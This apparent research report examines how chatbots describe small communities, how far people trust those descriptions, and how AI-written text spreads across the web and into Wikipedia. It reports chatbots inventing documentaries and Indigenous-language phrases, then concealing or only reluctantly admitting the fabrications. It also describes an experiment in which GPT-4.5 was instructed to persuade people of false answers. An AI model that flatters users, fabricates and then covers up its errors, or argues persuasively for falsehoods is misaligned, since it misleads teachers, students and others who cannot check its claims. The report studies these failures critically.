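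Models can also agree with one another about a society more than its members do. In *Carefully Considering Culture*, Pothugunta and Lalor (2026) had ten models answer World Values Survey questions as people from each of ten countries, using six versions of the prompt. They measured how well a single shared pattern explained the answers and compared the models with real respondents. On average, the models agreed with one another more than people did in 10 of 12 subject areas in the five more ethnically diverse countries, and in 8 of 12 in the five less diverse countries.

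The models sometimes agreed on the wrong answer. On science and technology, they agreed with each other more than people did in both groups of countries, but their shared answer matched the people's on only 36% of questions in the more diverse countries and 48% in the others. On happiness and well-being, the models agreed with each other less than people did. The comparison probably overstates how much separate companies' models agree, because each model contributed six sets of answers and five of the ten models were versions of Qwen. It also treats each country as one group, so it can't show whether models would report a consensus that doesn't exist within a people of 20,000.

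### Where the similarity begins

Models from different companies might resemble one another because they learned from similar web pages or because developers later trained them in similar ways. Fortier, Chen and West (2026) tried to find the stage at which the repetition appears in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*. Pretraining produces a *base model*, which developers usually train next on examples of requests and good answers (*instruction tuning*) and then on preferences. In two families of open models, answers were already very similar after instruction tuning, and the later stages made them only slightly more so. Preference training may therefore explain only a small part of the repetition.

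The researchers then tested whether instruction tuning creates the similarity or reveals it. They trained a small Llama base model on about 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, none of which involved time or the four other topics they planned to test. The trained model still strongly favored particular comparisons for most of those topics. Next they added one odd metaphor for each topic, including one that compared time to a sandwich. The model didn't adopt any of them, and 48% of its metaphors about time still used a river. It adopted a strange metaphor about time only after the training data included five to seven copies. But adding one example of a comparison the model already favored could make that comparison much more common.

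Base models strongly favored certain metaphors without any further training. When the researchers put "Sure! Happy to help" before the text that a base model had to continue, its metaphors became more uniform. Llama then compared time to a river in 87% of cases, while OLMo and Qwen compared it to a thief in 85% and 76%. All three most often compared language to a bridge and doubt to a shadow. Models can therefore each be repetitive and still differ from one another, so someone who asked only Llama would not learn that OLMo usually compared time to a thief.

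If facts about communities behave like metaphors, one corrected example about the year of mourning might have little effect on a model that already favors "seven days". But Fortier and colleagues studied only five topics and fairly small models, and a factual correction may be easier to learn than a comparison between time and a sandwich. They also found that how often a comparison appears in the pretraining text doesn't by itself predict whether a model will favor it. Adding pages about the year of mourning to the web might therefore change models' answers more or less than the number of pages would suggest.

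### Counting distinct claims

*What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2026) measured *epistemic diversity*, the variety of distinct claims about the world in a set of answers, rather than cosine similarity. Cosine similarity is a poor way to compare facts because contradictory sentences can score as similar. In the paper's example, "Claude Shannon is the father of information theory" and the same sentence with "not" in it have a similarity of 0.94. The study tested 27 models released between late 2022 and August 2025 on 155 topics, of which 125 were people, events and other subjects from 12 countries and 30 were general topics such as democracy.

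The method has three steps:

1. **Generate.** Each model answered 200 differently worded requests about every topic, such as a request for an essay. Models answered from parametric knowledge alone and also with retrieval, for a total of 1.7 million answers.
2. **Split.** Another model, Llama 3.1 70B, broke the answers into separate claims, three sentences at a time. This produced 70 million claims.
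3. **Cluster.** Software put two claims in the same cluster if each implied the other. "They mourn for seven days" and "Their mourning lasts a week" would go together, while "They mourn for a year" would start a new cluster.

The researchers then calculated *Hill–Shannon diversity*, a measure that ecologists use for species. It is the exponential of the entropy:

*D* = exp(−Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ)

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of claims that fall in cluster *i*. *D* equals the number of clusters when all are equally common and is lower when some are rare. It can be read as the effective number of claims. The table gives *D* for answers about mourning in the invented community.

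| Answers that readers get | Effective number of customs |
|---|---|
| All four customs, in their true proportions | 2.65 |
| The three most common customs, in their true proportions | 2.53 |
| All four customs after the sharpening described earlier | 1.79 |
| Always "seven days" | 1.00 |
| Ten invented mourning periods, equally often | 10.00 |

Sharpening lowers the score by about a third. Losing the fourth custom lowers it by only 5%, even though the 200 people who follow it have disappeared from the answers. The highest score goes to a model whose answers are all made up. So a high score doesn't mean that a description is true, and a small drop can hide the complete loss of a minority.

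Wright and colleagues also had to make the samples comparable, because a model with many rare claims needs a larger sample to capture them all. They estimated "coverage", which they define more narrowly than this report does, as how much of what a system would generate about a topic is already in its sample. The estimate depends mainly on how many claims appear only once. If 100 of 1,000 claims do, coverage is about 90%. The researchers then reduced each sample until its coverage matched that of the least complete one. A sample can have 100% coverage in this sense and still leave out most of a community's life if the model never mentions it.

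Epistemic diversity rose over the three years in every model family except Qwen. GPT-5, the newest model tested, scored 2,621, more than five times GPT-4o's score. When Wright and colleagues applied the Hivemind study's similarity measure to the same answers, most of this increase disappeared. This suggests that answers can sound alike while containing more distinct claims than before.

Ordinary web search was still more diverse. Up to 40 Google results per topic scored 3,110 on average, 18.7% above GPT-5. The true gap is probably larger, because the search results captured less of the available variety than the models' samples did. But this compares everything in 40 pages with everything in 200 answers, which is far more than any reader sees. Someone who opens only the first page may learn less than someone who reads one good chatbot answer.

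Larger models were less diverse than smaller ones. Medium-sized models scored about 910 without retrieval, small ones about 219 points more and large ones about 186 points less. Wright and colleagues suspect that large models memorize more and so repeat the same claims. But the study didn't check whether the claims were true, so some of the small models' variety may have come from errors. The scores may also be somewhat too high, because an automated check suggested that about 14% of the claims the software left unclustered belonged in an existing cluster.

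Retrieval raised the average score from about 940 to about 1,600. Topics related to the United States, India, Russia, France and China gained more than most, and gains were larger where the search results were more varied. The researchers ran the searches from the United States, which may have left out pages from elsewhere.

To see whose knowledge the models reflected, Wright and colleagues compared the models' claims about eight countries with Wikipedia articles in English and in a local language. For five countries, the claims that matched English Wikipedia were significantly more diverse than those that matched the local edition, and the reverse was true for none. They asked all the questions in English, so questions in Korean or Portuguese might have given a different result.

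These findings offer little evidence about small communities. To ensure the topics were well documented, the researchers chose only those whose English Wikipedia article was rated at least "C" for quality, which excludes stubs and other very thin articles. The list includes "Indigenous peoples in Brazil", but as a single topic for several hundred peoples. The scores also measure only how varied each system's own claims are. Two models could make the same 2,600 distinct claims about a topic, so rising diversity doesn't guarantee that a second chatbot will add anything.

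*Expressing Social Emotions* (2026) used the same formula to study how people from the United States, Mexico and Chile would express emotions. Models playing these people effectively used about three points of a six-point scale, while real people used about five. Different companies' models also tended toward similar patterns of ratings, so a reader who collected ratings from several of them would still miss much of the variety among people.

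### Nine peoples on both sides of a border

The study most relevant to small communities found large differences between models. In *Knowing Is Not Telling*, Sun, Chen and Jiang (2026) asked GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 eleven open questions, in English and in Chinese, about each of nine peoples who live on both sides of China's southwestern border. These include the Hani, called Akha in Thailand, and the Dulong, one of the smallest ethnic groups that China officially recognizes. The researchers looked for answers that reduced a people to a minority within one country, for instance by treating its relatives across the border as an afterthought.

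This happened in 10.1% of GPT-5.1's English answers and 62.6% of DeepSeek's Chinese answers. Both models did it more often in Chinese than in English. Some forms of the problem appeared in both models, but only DeepSeek replaced information about a people's culture with language about government policy toward minorities. Tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6-Max gave a similar result. Only Qwen, the one Chinese model of the three, used policy language. A reader of DeepSeek's Chinese answers could therefore learn something by asking GPT-5.1 in English.

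The models' descriptions often omitted information that the models gave when asked directly. The researchers also asked yes-or-no questions about ties across the border, and the models answered 80% of them correctly. Yet their open answers scored barely higher when they had answered the matching question correctly (8.50 on a scale from 4 to 12) than when they hadn't (8.35). One model answered yes when asked whether the Hani in China and the Akha in Thailand share a culture, then wrote in a separate description that they had no such connection. A direct question may therefore reveal more than a description from another chatbot, but the reader has to know what to ask.

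The evidence has limits. Sun and colleagues found the problem in 48% of answers about the Dulong and the related Rawang, and in 14% of those about the Jingpo and Kachin, but each figure rests on only 44 answers. An AI model scored every answer, and one knowledgeable person from each community scored 16 of them to check its scores. All nine peoples also have an official category in China that a model can fall back on, and many small communities don't. The invented community has no such category, and perhaps only five visitors have written about it. Two models could frame those visitors' notes quite differently, but if none of the visitors had met a family that mourns for a year, a reader who compared the two accounts still wouldn't find one.

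## Why people rely on descriptions they cannot check

A misleading description of a community does little harm if few people read it or if most readers check it. A chatbot is the default source on a community only if people ask it first and then look no further. Usage figures show that enormous numbers of people ask chatbots for information, but they show less clearly how many stop there.

### How many people ask

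ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users in early November 2026, 200 million more than two months earlier, according to IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026), which cites Adam Fry, OpenAI's head of consumer products. Some people may be counted more than once because they use multiple accounts or devices. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026) notes that OpenAI acknowledges this in its own research.

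Much of this use doesn't involve looking things up. Fry put ChatGPT's search-type queries at about a fifth of Google's, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT周活跃用户达12亿，搜索量达谷歌五分之一*, a machine-written summary of Fry's remarks. That count includes only requests for information that made ChatGPT search the web, not questions it answered from what it learned in training.

Chatbots seem to have added to searching more than they have replaced it. Graphite, a marketing firm, estimates that total searching across search engines and chatbots grew by 26% worldwide between 2024 and 2025, and that people used search engines no less than before. However, *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) reports a survey of 187 chatbot users, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, in which 19 said that chatbots were replacing search engines for them.

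The best figures are about news. The Reuters Institute, a research center at Oxford, found that weekly use of generative AI for any purpose rose from 18% to 34% across six countries between 2024 and 2025. Its 2026 survey covered almost 100,000 people in 48 markets, according to the University of Oxford, and 10% used chatbots for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier. Use grew mostly in parts of Asia, Africa, Latin America, and southern and eastern Europe, while Press Gazette reports no rise in Britain or the United States. Only 1% called AI their main source of news, according to NewscastStudio's *Reuters Institute releases 2026 Digital News Report* (2026), so chatbots are not the default source for news.

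But how people get news may be a poor guide to where they take questions about communities. Most people who follow the news already have a newspaper, channel or social media feed they turn to, while hardly anyone has a regular source on Murut Kolor funerals. A chatbot could easily be the first source on subjects like that while remaining a minor source of news. This is a guess, because the figures cover news or searching in general, not how often people ask about a culture, a religion or a people, or where they go first when they do.

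### When the search engine writes the answer

People can also read a model's description without choosing to ask a chatbot. Google shows AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, with many search results. It also offers AI Mode, where people can chat with one of its Gemini models. Google's *A new era for AI Search* describes changes from May 2026 that let someone reading an Overview ask a follow-up question there and continue in AI Mode. The search box expands for longer questions, accepts images, files and videos, and suggests wording.

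Google reports that AI Mode passed a billion monthly users within a year of its launch, and that searchers still get a range of results. WrittenlyHub's *Google Redesigns Its Search Box and Merges AI Overviews with AI Mode* puts the audience for AI Overviews at 2.5 billion people a month. AI Mode has not become Google's standard way of answering, but the search analyst Haynes, quoted by PPC Land, thinks Google is getting close. After trying the new path from a search into AI Mode, Haynes said, "I didn't have to click on any of these websites."

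The suggested wording could matter a lot for a small community. It might lead people to ask how mourning customs differ between families, which few would think to ask on their own, or steer them toward a question that a single number can answer.

Readers can open the pages behind an AI answer, but probably more than half of those who use chatbots for news do so only sometimes or never. In the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey, 42% of these users said they always or often clicked through to the original sources, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* gives a figure of only 4%, probably as a share of everyone surveyed, since 10% use chatbots for news and 42% of that is about 4%.

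Other evidence suggests that many people don't check. Ryser and colleagues cite a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on chatbots' output without verifying it. Traffic from Google to more than 2,500 news sites fell by 33% between November 2024 and November 2025, according to The Nation Thailand's *Social media overtakes news websites as AI reshapes global media*. The Reuters Institute doesn't blame AI alone for the drop.

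Even a reader who opens the source may not have checked the answer, because for the invented community the link will lead back to an account by one of the five visitors.

### Lessons on Indigenous history

Australia's national curriculum requires teachers to include Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander histories and cultures, and many feel unprepared. *What teachers need to know before using AI for Indigenous education* (Alterator, Maddox and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than half of teachers over 35 lack confidence in this area. Some fear doing the wrong thing, and others know little about the protocols. A teacher in this position has good reason to ask a chatbot for help but little ability to judge the answer before passing it on to a whole class.

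Researchers led by Alterator at La Trobe University in Melbourne tested ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot with requests that imitated teachers of varying experience. In one test, they asked for a Welcome to Country, a ceremony that only an elder can perform. ChatGPT called the request "wonderful" and produced guidance for an Acknowledgement of Country, which anyone can give, but still called it a Welcome. Copilot explained the difference correctly but added made-up phrases in an Indigenous language. When the researchers challenged it, it removed the phrases without acknowledging the problem.

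For a lesson on Indigenous Australians in the Second World War, ChatGPT listed documentaries that don't exist. When the researchers questioned the list, it gave them detailed strategies for finding the films. They had to press it repeatedly before it replied that the films didn't exist.

A teacher would eventually discover that a documentary doesn't exist when trying to play it. Made-up words are much harder to catch, because a teacher who speaks no Aboriginal language would have to find someone who speaks the right one of Australia's many. Other problems involved no false statements. One lesson plan told students to write from the perspective of an Indigenous person during the war and to "emphasise empathy", which could easily produce racist caricatures. Another, for physics, suggested comparing Indigenous perspectives with "scientific explanations of flight", as though Indigenous knowledge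 could not be scientific.

An Aboriginal student in the class might recognize that the phrases are nonsense. To say so, she would have to correct her teacher in front of everyone, and the teacher might believe the fluent printout instead. If she says nothing, the teacher may assume the lesson went well and use it again next year.

Alterator and colleagues recommend two existing Australian frameworks for choosing teaching materials, YARNS and the AIATSIS Guide, which Indigenous authors developed or helped to develop. Teachers can use both to check who made a resource, whom it credits and how it represents people. A teacher who can't tell whether a phrase is real can still check who wrote it. The chatbots' output consistently failed these checks, partly because it did not credit the people whose knowledge it used. La Trobe University's *GenAI and teaching Indigenous history* also reports that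 these tools often disconnect Indigenous knowledge from its authors and custodians. However, a chatbot's accurate answers would usually fail a check on authorship too.

The researchers' article gives examples but no failure rates, and it doesn't estimate how many teachers use chatbots this way. Newer models may do better. Most of the requests were about Indigenous Australians in general. They belong to hundreds of peoples, and a chatbot would probably have even less information about any one of them.

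A wrong description could do even more harm in an asylum case. Suppose a woman from the invented community applies for asylum and mentions that her family is mourning her father for a year. An official who isn't sure she comes from the community asks an AI tool about its customs and reads "They mourn for seven days." The woman could correct the description, but the official may treat the mismatch as evidence that she is lying.

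### Advisers that were always wrong

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments to test whether people stop relying on a chatbot after it has misled them a few times. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions and rated their confidence in each answer. Fifteen questions were about physics, six about probability, five about general facts and four about logic. One question was whether a billiard ball or a scaled-down Earth of the same size would be smoother.

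Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes per question, and answered them again. In the first three experiments, the adviser was GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model. The researchers told it to argue for a particular answer as persuasively as it could and allowed it to use false statements. In the first four conversations, it always argued for the right answer with some participants and always for the wrong answer with others. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant.

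Some participants learned the correct answer after every conversation, and others never did. The table shows how many switched to the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation.

| Experiment | Participants | Fifth question | Learned the correct answers? | Adviser right four times | Adviser wrong four times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 123 students | One they were unsure about | Yes | 95% | 61% |
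| 2 | 128 students | One they were unsure about | No | 90% | 89% |
| 3 | 106 students | One they were sure about and had right | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| 3 | 97 students | One they were sure about and had right | No | 38% | 48% |

In Experiments 1 and 2, the adviser was right about the fifth question half the time. These experiments also included an adviser that had been right in two of the first four conversations, but the table omits its results. Participants who learned the correct answers became warier of the bad adviser, but 61% still followed it. Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance because participants were so unsure. In Experiment 1, average confidence in the fifth answer rose from 21% to 76% after the conversation, while accuracy went from 51% to 47%.

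Experiment 2 most closely resembles reading about an unfamiliar community. The participants knew little about the fifth question, and nobody told them whether the earlier advice had been right. They were as likely to follow the adviser that had always been wrong as the one that had always been right.

Experiment 3 made persuasion harder. The fifth question was the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average, and the adviser argued for the wrong answer. Among participants who never learned the correct answers, the adviser that had always been wrong still persuaded 48%, and the one that had always been right persuaded 38%, a difference small enough to be chance. Other participants saw only a one-line hint giving the adviser's answer. Without feedback, hints from a source that had always been wrong persuaded 16%, so much of the effect came from the conversation.

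Feedback on an adviser's accuracy helped people resist a bad adviser, but it made a good adviser's single false answer more convincing. In Experiment 3, when an adviser that had been right four times gave a false answer, 67% of participants who knew its record abandoned a correct answer, compared with 38% of those who didn't.

### People and chatbots as advisers

In Experiment 4, 263 American adults received advice from either GPT-5 or another participant, and learned the correct answers as they went along. Over the five conversations, those advised by GPT-5 ended up agreeing with it 83% of the time, while those advised by a person ended up agreeing 65% of the time. The instructions called both "an advisor", but 94% of those who had talked to GPT-5 guessed afterwards that it was an AI system.

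This result doesn't show that readers would believe a chatbot over a member of the community it describes. The human advisers were ordinary participants who often knew little about the question, and GPT-5's messages were about four times as long as theirs. A woman from the invented community would know far more about how it mourns than these advisers knew about physics. A closer test would compare a chatbot with a community member and tell some readers which was which.

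Participants also trusted GPT-5 from the start. When it disagreed with them in the first conversation, before it had any track record, 83% ended up agreeing with it, compared with 50% for the human advisers. Jones and colleagues conclude that people start with high trust in these systems and lose it when they learn of mistakes.

Prior knowledge gave some protection against false answers. Across the four experiments, participants who were only 50% confident were about as likely to accept a false answer from an AI adviser as a true one. At 90% confidence, they were about 17 percentage points more likely to accept the true answer. People who described themselves as experts in a subject were no harder to persuade, but those who enjoy effortful thinking were slightly harder. A reader who has never heard of a community has no confident belief to compare with the chatbot's answer.

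None of the questions concerned a culture, so applying these results to descriptions of communities is an inference. The effect could be stronger for communities, because nobody can work out how long a community mourns by reasoning alone, as a patient person can with a probability problem. It could be weaker in ordinary use, because developers don't normally tell chatbots to argue for wrong answers, and participants had no money at stake. Jones and colleagues measured opinions only immediately after each conversation, and they recruited the participants for the first three experiments from one American university.

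### Why an outsider gets no feedback

People discover some bad advice when they follow it and a program crashes, a cake doesn't rise, or a train isn't at the platform. But when a chatbot gives the wrong mourning period for a community on the other side of the world, nothing happens to reveal the error, and most readers will never meet anyone who could correct them.

Even visiting a community may not correct a false belief about it. Suppose a reader has learned that everyone in the invented community mourns for seven days, then stays with a randomly chosen family. Because 60% of families do mourn for seven days, the visit will probably confirm the mistake, and there is a 22% chance that visits to three families in a row would all confirm it. Even if the family mourns for a year, a guest who leaves after a week might never find out, and grieving hosts may be too polite or too tired to correct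 anyone.

Checking other websites or chatbots may not help, because they may rely on the same pages written by visitors. A chatbot's stated confidence is not a substitute for feedback either, because most models were overconfident on MSQA.

The feedback people get on other subjects can make them trust a chatbot's descriptions of small communities too much. Suppose someone asks a chatbot 200 questions in a year, checks 50 of the answers and finds that 45 are right. They could reasonably conclude that it is right about 90% of the time. But if two of the unchecked answers were about small communities, and the chatbot is right about such communities only 40% of the time, that estimate would be far too high for those two answers. The person has tested the chatbot on train times and spreadsheets, and has no way to see that it is less reliable on mourning customs.

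In Experiment 3, a good record made a false answer more persuasive. This suggests that a better chatbot could mislead people more often about small communities. If a new model improves on well-documented subjects and stays the same on the rest, its users will trust it more on every subject.

### Visitors who doubted themselves

People sometimes accept a machine's description even when they can see for themselves that it's wrong. In *If These Walls Could Talk*, Løvlie (2026) recalls a study in which museum visitors browsed an art collection by motif, such as flowers or skulls. An image recognition system had sorted the works and made some strange mistakes, labeling a picture of open-heart surgery a "guitar" and a spear a "flute". Many visitors didn't notice. Others gave the system the benefit of the doubt and questioned their own interpretation.

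In another of Løvlie's studies, an art museum showed visitors readings of their feelings from an "emotion detection system." The system's reliability was questionable, but many participants trusted it over their own memory of what they had felt. If people can defer to a system even on their own feelings, which they usually know best, then a young member of the invented community who grew up in a distant city might well trust a chatbot's description of the community over an aunt's.

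These systems recognized images and emotions but did not hold conversations. Løvlie describes what visitors did but doesn't say how many did it. Art also invites people to consider unlikely interpretations, so some visitors may have been playing along with the description of a flute as a spear.

Løvlie's other example, which does involve a chatbot, suggests that people may prefer one that answers everything. A student, Engstrøm, built a talking mannequin of a nineteenth-century striker for the Workers Museum in Copenhagen and instructed it to rely on the museum's historical sources and to say so when they didn't contain an answer. When visitors asked about its favorite dish or whether it had pets, it replied that it knew nothing about that. The more the designers restricted it, the less visitors and museum staff liked it. A company that wants people to keep using its chatbot has a similar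 reason to let it answer questions about mourning customs, even when it has little information about them.

### Distrust and differences between countries

Many people do distrust chatbots. Only 44% of those who actively use AI for news trust the news it gives them, according to The Decoder. In the survey by Ryser and colleagues, 82% of users already knew that chatbots can hallucinate, and 68% had noticed it themselves. When asked how such errors had affected their trust, 31% reported a significant loss, 20% a minor loss and 49% no change. A few seem to have lost trust when the survey itself showed them an example. The researchers recruited participants through their university, LinkedIn and e-mail, so these users may be more aware of the problem than most.

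About one in ten respondents adjusted their trust to the situation. One of them would never trust ChatGPT on important, complex questions in areas they knew nothing about, but relied on it heavily for everyday ones. This rule is sensible, but a question about a small community can be either kind. A tourist who wonders how long people mourn will probably treat it as an everyday question, but a mistake would be serious for the bereaved family next door.

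People can also distrust a chatbot and still follow it. In Jones and colleagues' first experiment, participants rated the adviser that had always been wrong an average of 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, yet 61% adopted its answer in the last conversation. Surveys that ask about trust may therefore underestimate how much people rely on chatbots. People also need some knowledge to notice errors. In Ryser and colleagues' survey, more than half of the users who had noticed hallucinations recognized them by the poor quality of the content, and some did so because an answer contradicted common sense. A false account of an unfamiliar funeral can be well written and consistent with common sense.

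How humanlike people find a chatbot also differs between countries. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) had 1,100 people in ten countries chat with GPT-4o in their own languages and rate it from 1 (completely machinelike) to 5 (completely humanlike). The average rating was 3.98 in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil, and 3.29 in the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea.

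The researchers then tested whether people trust a more humanlike chatbot more. They recruited 2,400 people in six of these countries and gave some a chatbot with a human name, an informal style and a warm manner, and others a plainer, more factual one. People wrote more to the humanlike version. But in a game where they could entrust up to 100 points to the chatbot, they gave both versions almost the same amount. Making a chatbot sound more like a machine may therefore do little to reduce misplaced trust.

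That overall result may hide differences between countries. Brazilians reported more trust in the humanlike chatbot, while Japanese participants reported less trust in a version that looked and wrote more like a person but stayed factual. These comparisons are exploratory, with only about 100 people per version in each country, and the conversations were about everyday topics such as food. The samples were national, so they can't show how members of a small community would react to a chatbot, including one describing their own customs.

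## How AI-written descriptions return to the web and to later models

A teacher who asks a chatbot how the invented community mourns might put the answer on a class website. A travel writer might copy it into a guide, and someone who makes money from ads might publish a thousand such answers in a week. Each adds another page about the community that a later model could learn from.

AI-written descriptions of a community create a feedback loop only if people publish them, they outnumber or displace what members of the community write, crawlers collect them, and later models repeat them. Researchers have measured the publishing and the crawling fairly well, at least in English. The evidence that AI text displaces a community's own writing comes from a handful of cases, and the evidence about later models comes mostly from experiments with very small models.

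### How much of the web AI writes

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, examined 5.1 million pages that Common Crawl saved between January 2019 and August 2026. They left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of text. In August 2026, about 24% of the remaining pages contained text that a language model had written or edited. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. These figures reflect both what was published and which pages Common Crawl saved. Most developers draw on this archive, which already contains the AI-written text.

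The share varies a lot between kinds of pages.

| Kind of page | Share with AI-written or AI-edited text, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| English only | 32.8% |
| English and another language | 20.2% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| On the least-connected sites | 27.5% |
| On the best-connected sites | 11.6% |
| .com sites | 29.5% |
| .org sites | 14.6% |
| .edu sites | 6.1% |
| .gov sites | 5.8% |

A site is well connected if many other well-connected sites link to it, as they do to the Internet Archive. The least-connected group contains 90% of all sites, including personal pages and the sites of small businesses and local organizations. The few web pages about a small community are probably on sites like these, such as a former visitor's blog or a village association's home page. The two least-connected groups account for almost four-fifths of the growth in AI text since the end of 2021. Most outsiders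 would describe the community in English or another large language, so the English figure may be a better guide to their descriptions than the figure for pages without English.

Visokay and colleagues note that the marketing firm Graphite found that AI's share of *new* English-language articles leveled off between early 2025 and early 2026. This is compatible with a rising share of all pages. If half of new pages are AI-written, the share of all pages will keep climbing towards half as older pages disappear.

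The 24% includes pages that a person wrote and a chatbot corrected. Suppose a woman in the invented community writes about the year she mourned her father and asks a chatbot to fix her English. Her page would count as AI-edited, even though it is the kind of first-hand account the web was missing. The study also doesn't sort pages by subject, so nobody knows what share of the pages about small communities AI has written.

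### What the detectors miss

No program can tell for certain whether a person wrote a page. If a detector catches a share *s* of AI-written pages and wrongly flags a share *f* of human ones, and a share *p* of all pages are AI-written, the share it flags will be

*q* = *s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*)

Suppose the detector catches 80% of AI-written pages (*s*), wrongly flags 5% of human-written pages (*f*), and flags 20% of all pages. The share of pages that are AI-written (*p*) is then also 20%. But if the detector caught only 40% of the AI-written pages in a small language, and *f* was still 5%, the same 20% flag rate would mean that 43% of the pages in that language were AI-written.

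Visokay and colleagues corrected for both kinds of detector error. They used pages saved before 2022, when the web held hardly any AI text, to measure how often a detector flags human writing, and test texts of known origin to measure how much AI text it misses. They combined two detectors for English pages but used only one for non-English pages, because the other caught only 15% of AI-written text in a test in other languages. They also estimated a single set of error rates for all non-English pages, and only one of their four test collections was multilingual, covering nine languages. The 17% figure is therefore reasonable for large languages as a group but gives almost no information about Nahuatl or Fijian.

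A developer could use detectors to keep AI text out of training data, but they would mistakenly exclude some human writing. In October 2026, the Caine Prize for African Writing placed its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of it. The author denies using AI, and the organizers had not reached a conclusion when Visokay and colleagues wrote. If a filter dropped the only page on a community's burial songs, no journalist would be following the case, and the page's writer would probably never find out.

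### Language books by people who don't exist

The First Peoples' Cultural Council (2026), which supports Indigenous languages in British Columbia, warns that Amazon and similar sites sell AI-generated vocabulary books that are full of false information and credited to authors who don't exist.

Laurie McLeod-Shabogesic, who coordinates Anishinaabemowin language work for the Anishinabek Nation in Canada, collects books on the language and ordered a fraudulent one on sight, according to Anishinabek News' *Fraudulent Anishinaabemowin resources a serious concern*. The book had an attractive layout but inaccurate translations throughout. McLeod-Shabogesic says the sellers invent a lifelong teacher and language advocate as the author, then change the teacher's name and community for the next language. If someone who works on the language full time can buy such a book by mistake, a beginner has little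 chance of spotting it.

Arppe (2024), in *AI*, a technical report from the University of Alberta, analyzed a series that included books on Plains Cree nouns, verbs and adjectives. Arppe argued that critics who wanted the books taken down would have to show systematically that the books were fraudulent gibberish. Only the adjectives volume had sample pages to examine.

APTN News' *Amazon removes questionable Plains Cree language book* describes what seems to be the same volume. APTN found no trace of its supposed author, a Cree instructor named Thomas Bear, and its ISBN matched no known book. All three customer reviewers called it a scam, and one pointed out that Cree doesn't really have adjectives. Amazon removed the book after APTN got in touch. APTN leaves open whether AI wrote it, but someone who applied an English outline to every language in turn might well produce a volume on adjectives.

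The First Peoples' Cultural Council argues that false material can do disproportionate harm to languages with few fluent speakers. Someone who learns bad Spanish from a book will soon hear good Spanish, but someone learning a language with thirty elderly speakers might not soon hear it spoken well, and might teach the mistakes to children.

These cases show that people publish such books and that even an experienced collector can order one believing it is genuine. None of the reports gives sales figures. A web crawler also wouldn't normally collect the full text of a paid book, though it could collect the listing and sample pages. And because the books are about words, a specialist can prove an error in them. A Cree linguist can show that a word doesn't exist, but it would take a survey to show that no family in the invented community mourns for three days.

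### An encyclopedia almost without speakers

Wikipedia is easy for crawlers to collect, and in a language with little other text online, it can make up much of a model's training text in that language. Greenlandic has roughly 60,000 speakers and has been Greenland's official language since 2009, yet people who didn't speak it wrote much of its Wikipedia. Eurac Research's *Greenland*, drawing on a 2025 investigation by MIT Technology Review, reports that they used machine translation. Kenneth Wehr, who tried to rescue the site, found that many pages looked like Greenlandic only to people who didn't know the language. The pages contained meaningless words and absurd factual errors, and were often impossible to read.

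The Language Committee, which oversees Wikipedia's language editions, accepted a proposal to close the Greenlandic one in September 2025. Meta-Wiki's *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia* (2025) gives the committee's reasons. Only one or two Greenlandic users had contributed in twenty years, and the edition had hardly grown in the last five. Most articles were short or unintelligible. The one active administrator, who had academic training in Greenlandic, had to keep finding and deleting machine-made nonsense. The committee also noted that people in Greenland seemed to view the project negatively. It decided to move any remaining content to the Incubator, a site where volunteers prepare new editions.

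There was more AI text here than writing by Greenlandic speakers, but it displaced little of their writing because most speakers had stayed away from the start. The first machine translations came from experimental programs that predate today's chatbots. The empty encyclopedia attracted outsiders who wanted to fill it, and the new tools let them do so without knowing the language.

Eurac Research describes the danger as a "doom loop", in which bad translations become training text for the next translation system, which then translates worse. This is plausible, but the article doesn't trace any particular error into a later model. A linguist could test it by listing nonsense words that appear only in the Greenlandic edition and checking whether newer models use them. Even after the edition closes, developers may still train on pages that the administrator deleted, because Common Crawl keeps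 its old snapshots.

A well-written edition would still have left people out, because standard Greenlandic comes from the west coast. Speakers of Tunumiisut in the east and Inuktun in the far north have only a limited understanding of it and must learn it for school and official business. Even without AI, an encyclopedia in the standard language could make Greenland look more uniform than it is.

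A Wikipedia edition can work even if its language has few speakers. Nawat got its own Wikipedia in January 2026, though the 2024 census of El Salvador counted only 1,135 native speakers, about one for every fifty speakers of Greenlandic. Global Voices' *Nawat language now has its own Wikipedia* (2026) describes a collective called Timumachtikan Nawat, which brings together elders and other native speakers, people with family ties to the language, activists and new learners. The collective had run workshops online and in person for several years. By December 2026 the edition was tiny, with 266 articles and 16 active users, but those users could read and correct one another's articles.

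### Translation into a hundred Wikipedias

Machine translation has done better where editors were ready to work with it. In January 2019, Wikipedia added Google Translate to the tool that volunteers use to translate articles. Some languages got it later than others, and some didn't get it at all. Zhu and Walker (2026), in *The AI Democratization Paradox*, used these differences as a natural experiment covering more than 100 editions. The method compares how much translation changed in languages with and without Google Translate. If translations had doubled in languages that got it and risen by a tenth in languages that didn't, only the difference would be attributed to Google Translate.

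Translation increased by 139%, and the additional articles drew an estimated 12.3 million page views over two years. Zhu and Walker found no loss of quality or readership. Volunteers also translated women's biographies at twice the rate one would expect from the existing articles, which suggests some had wanted to fill that gap but lacked the means.

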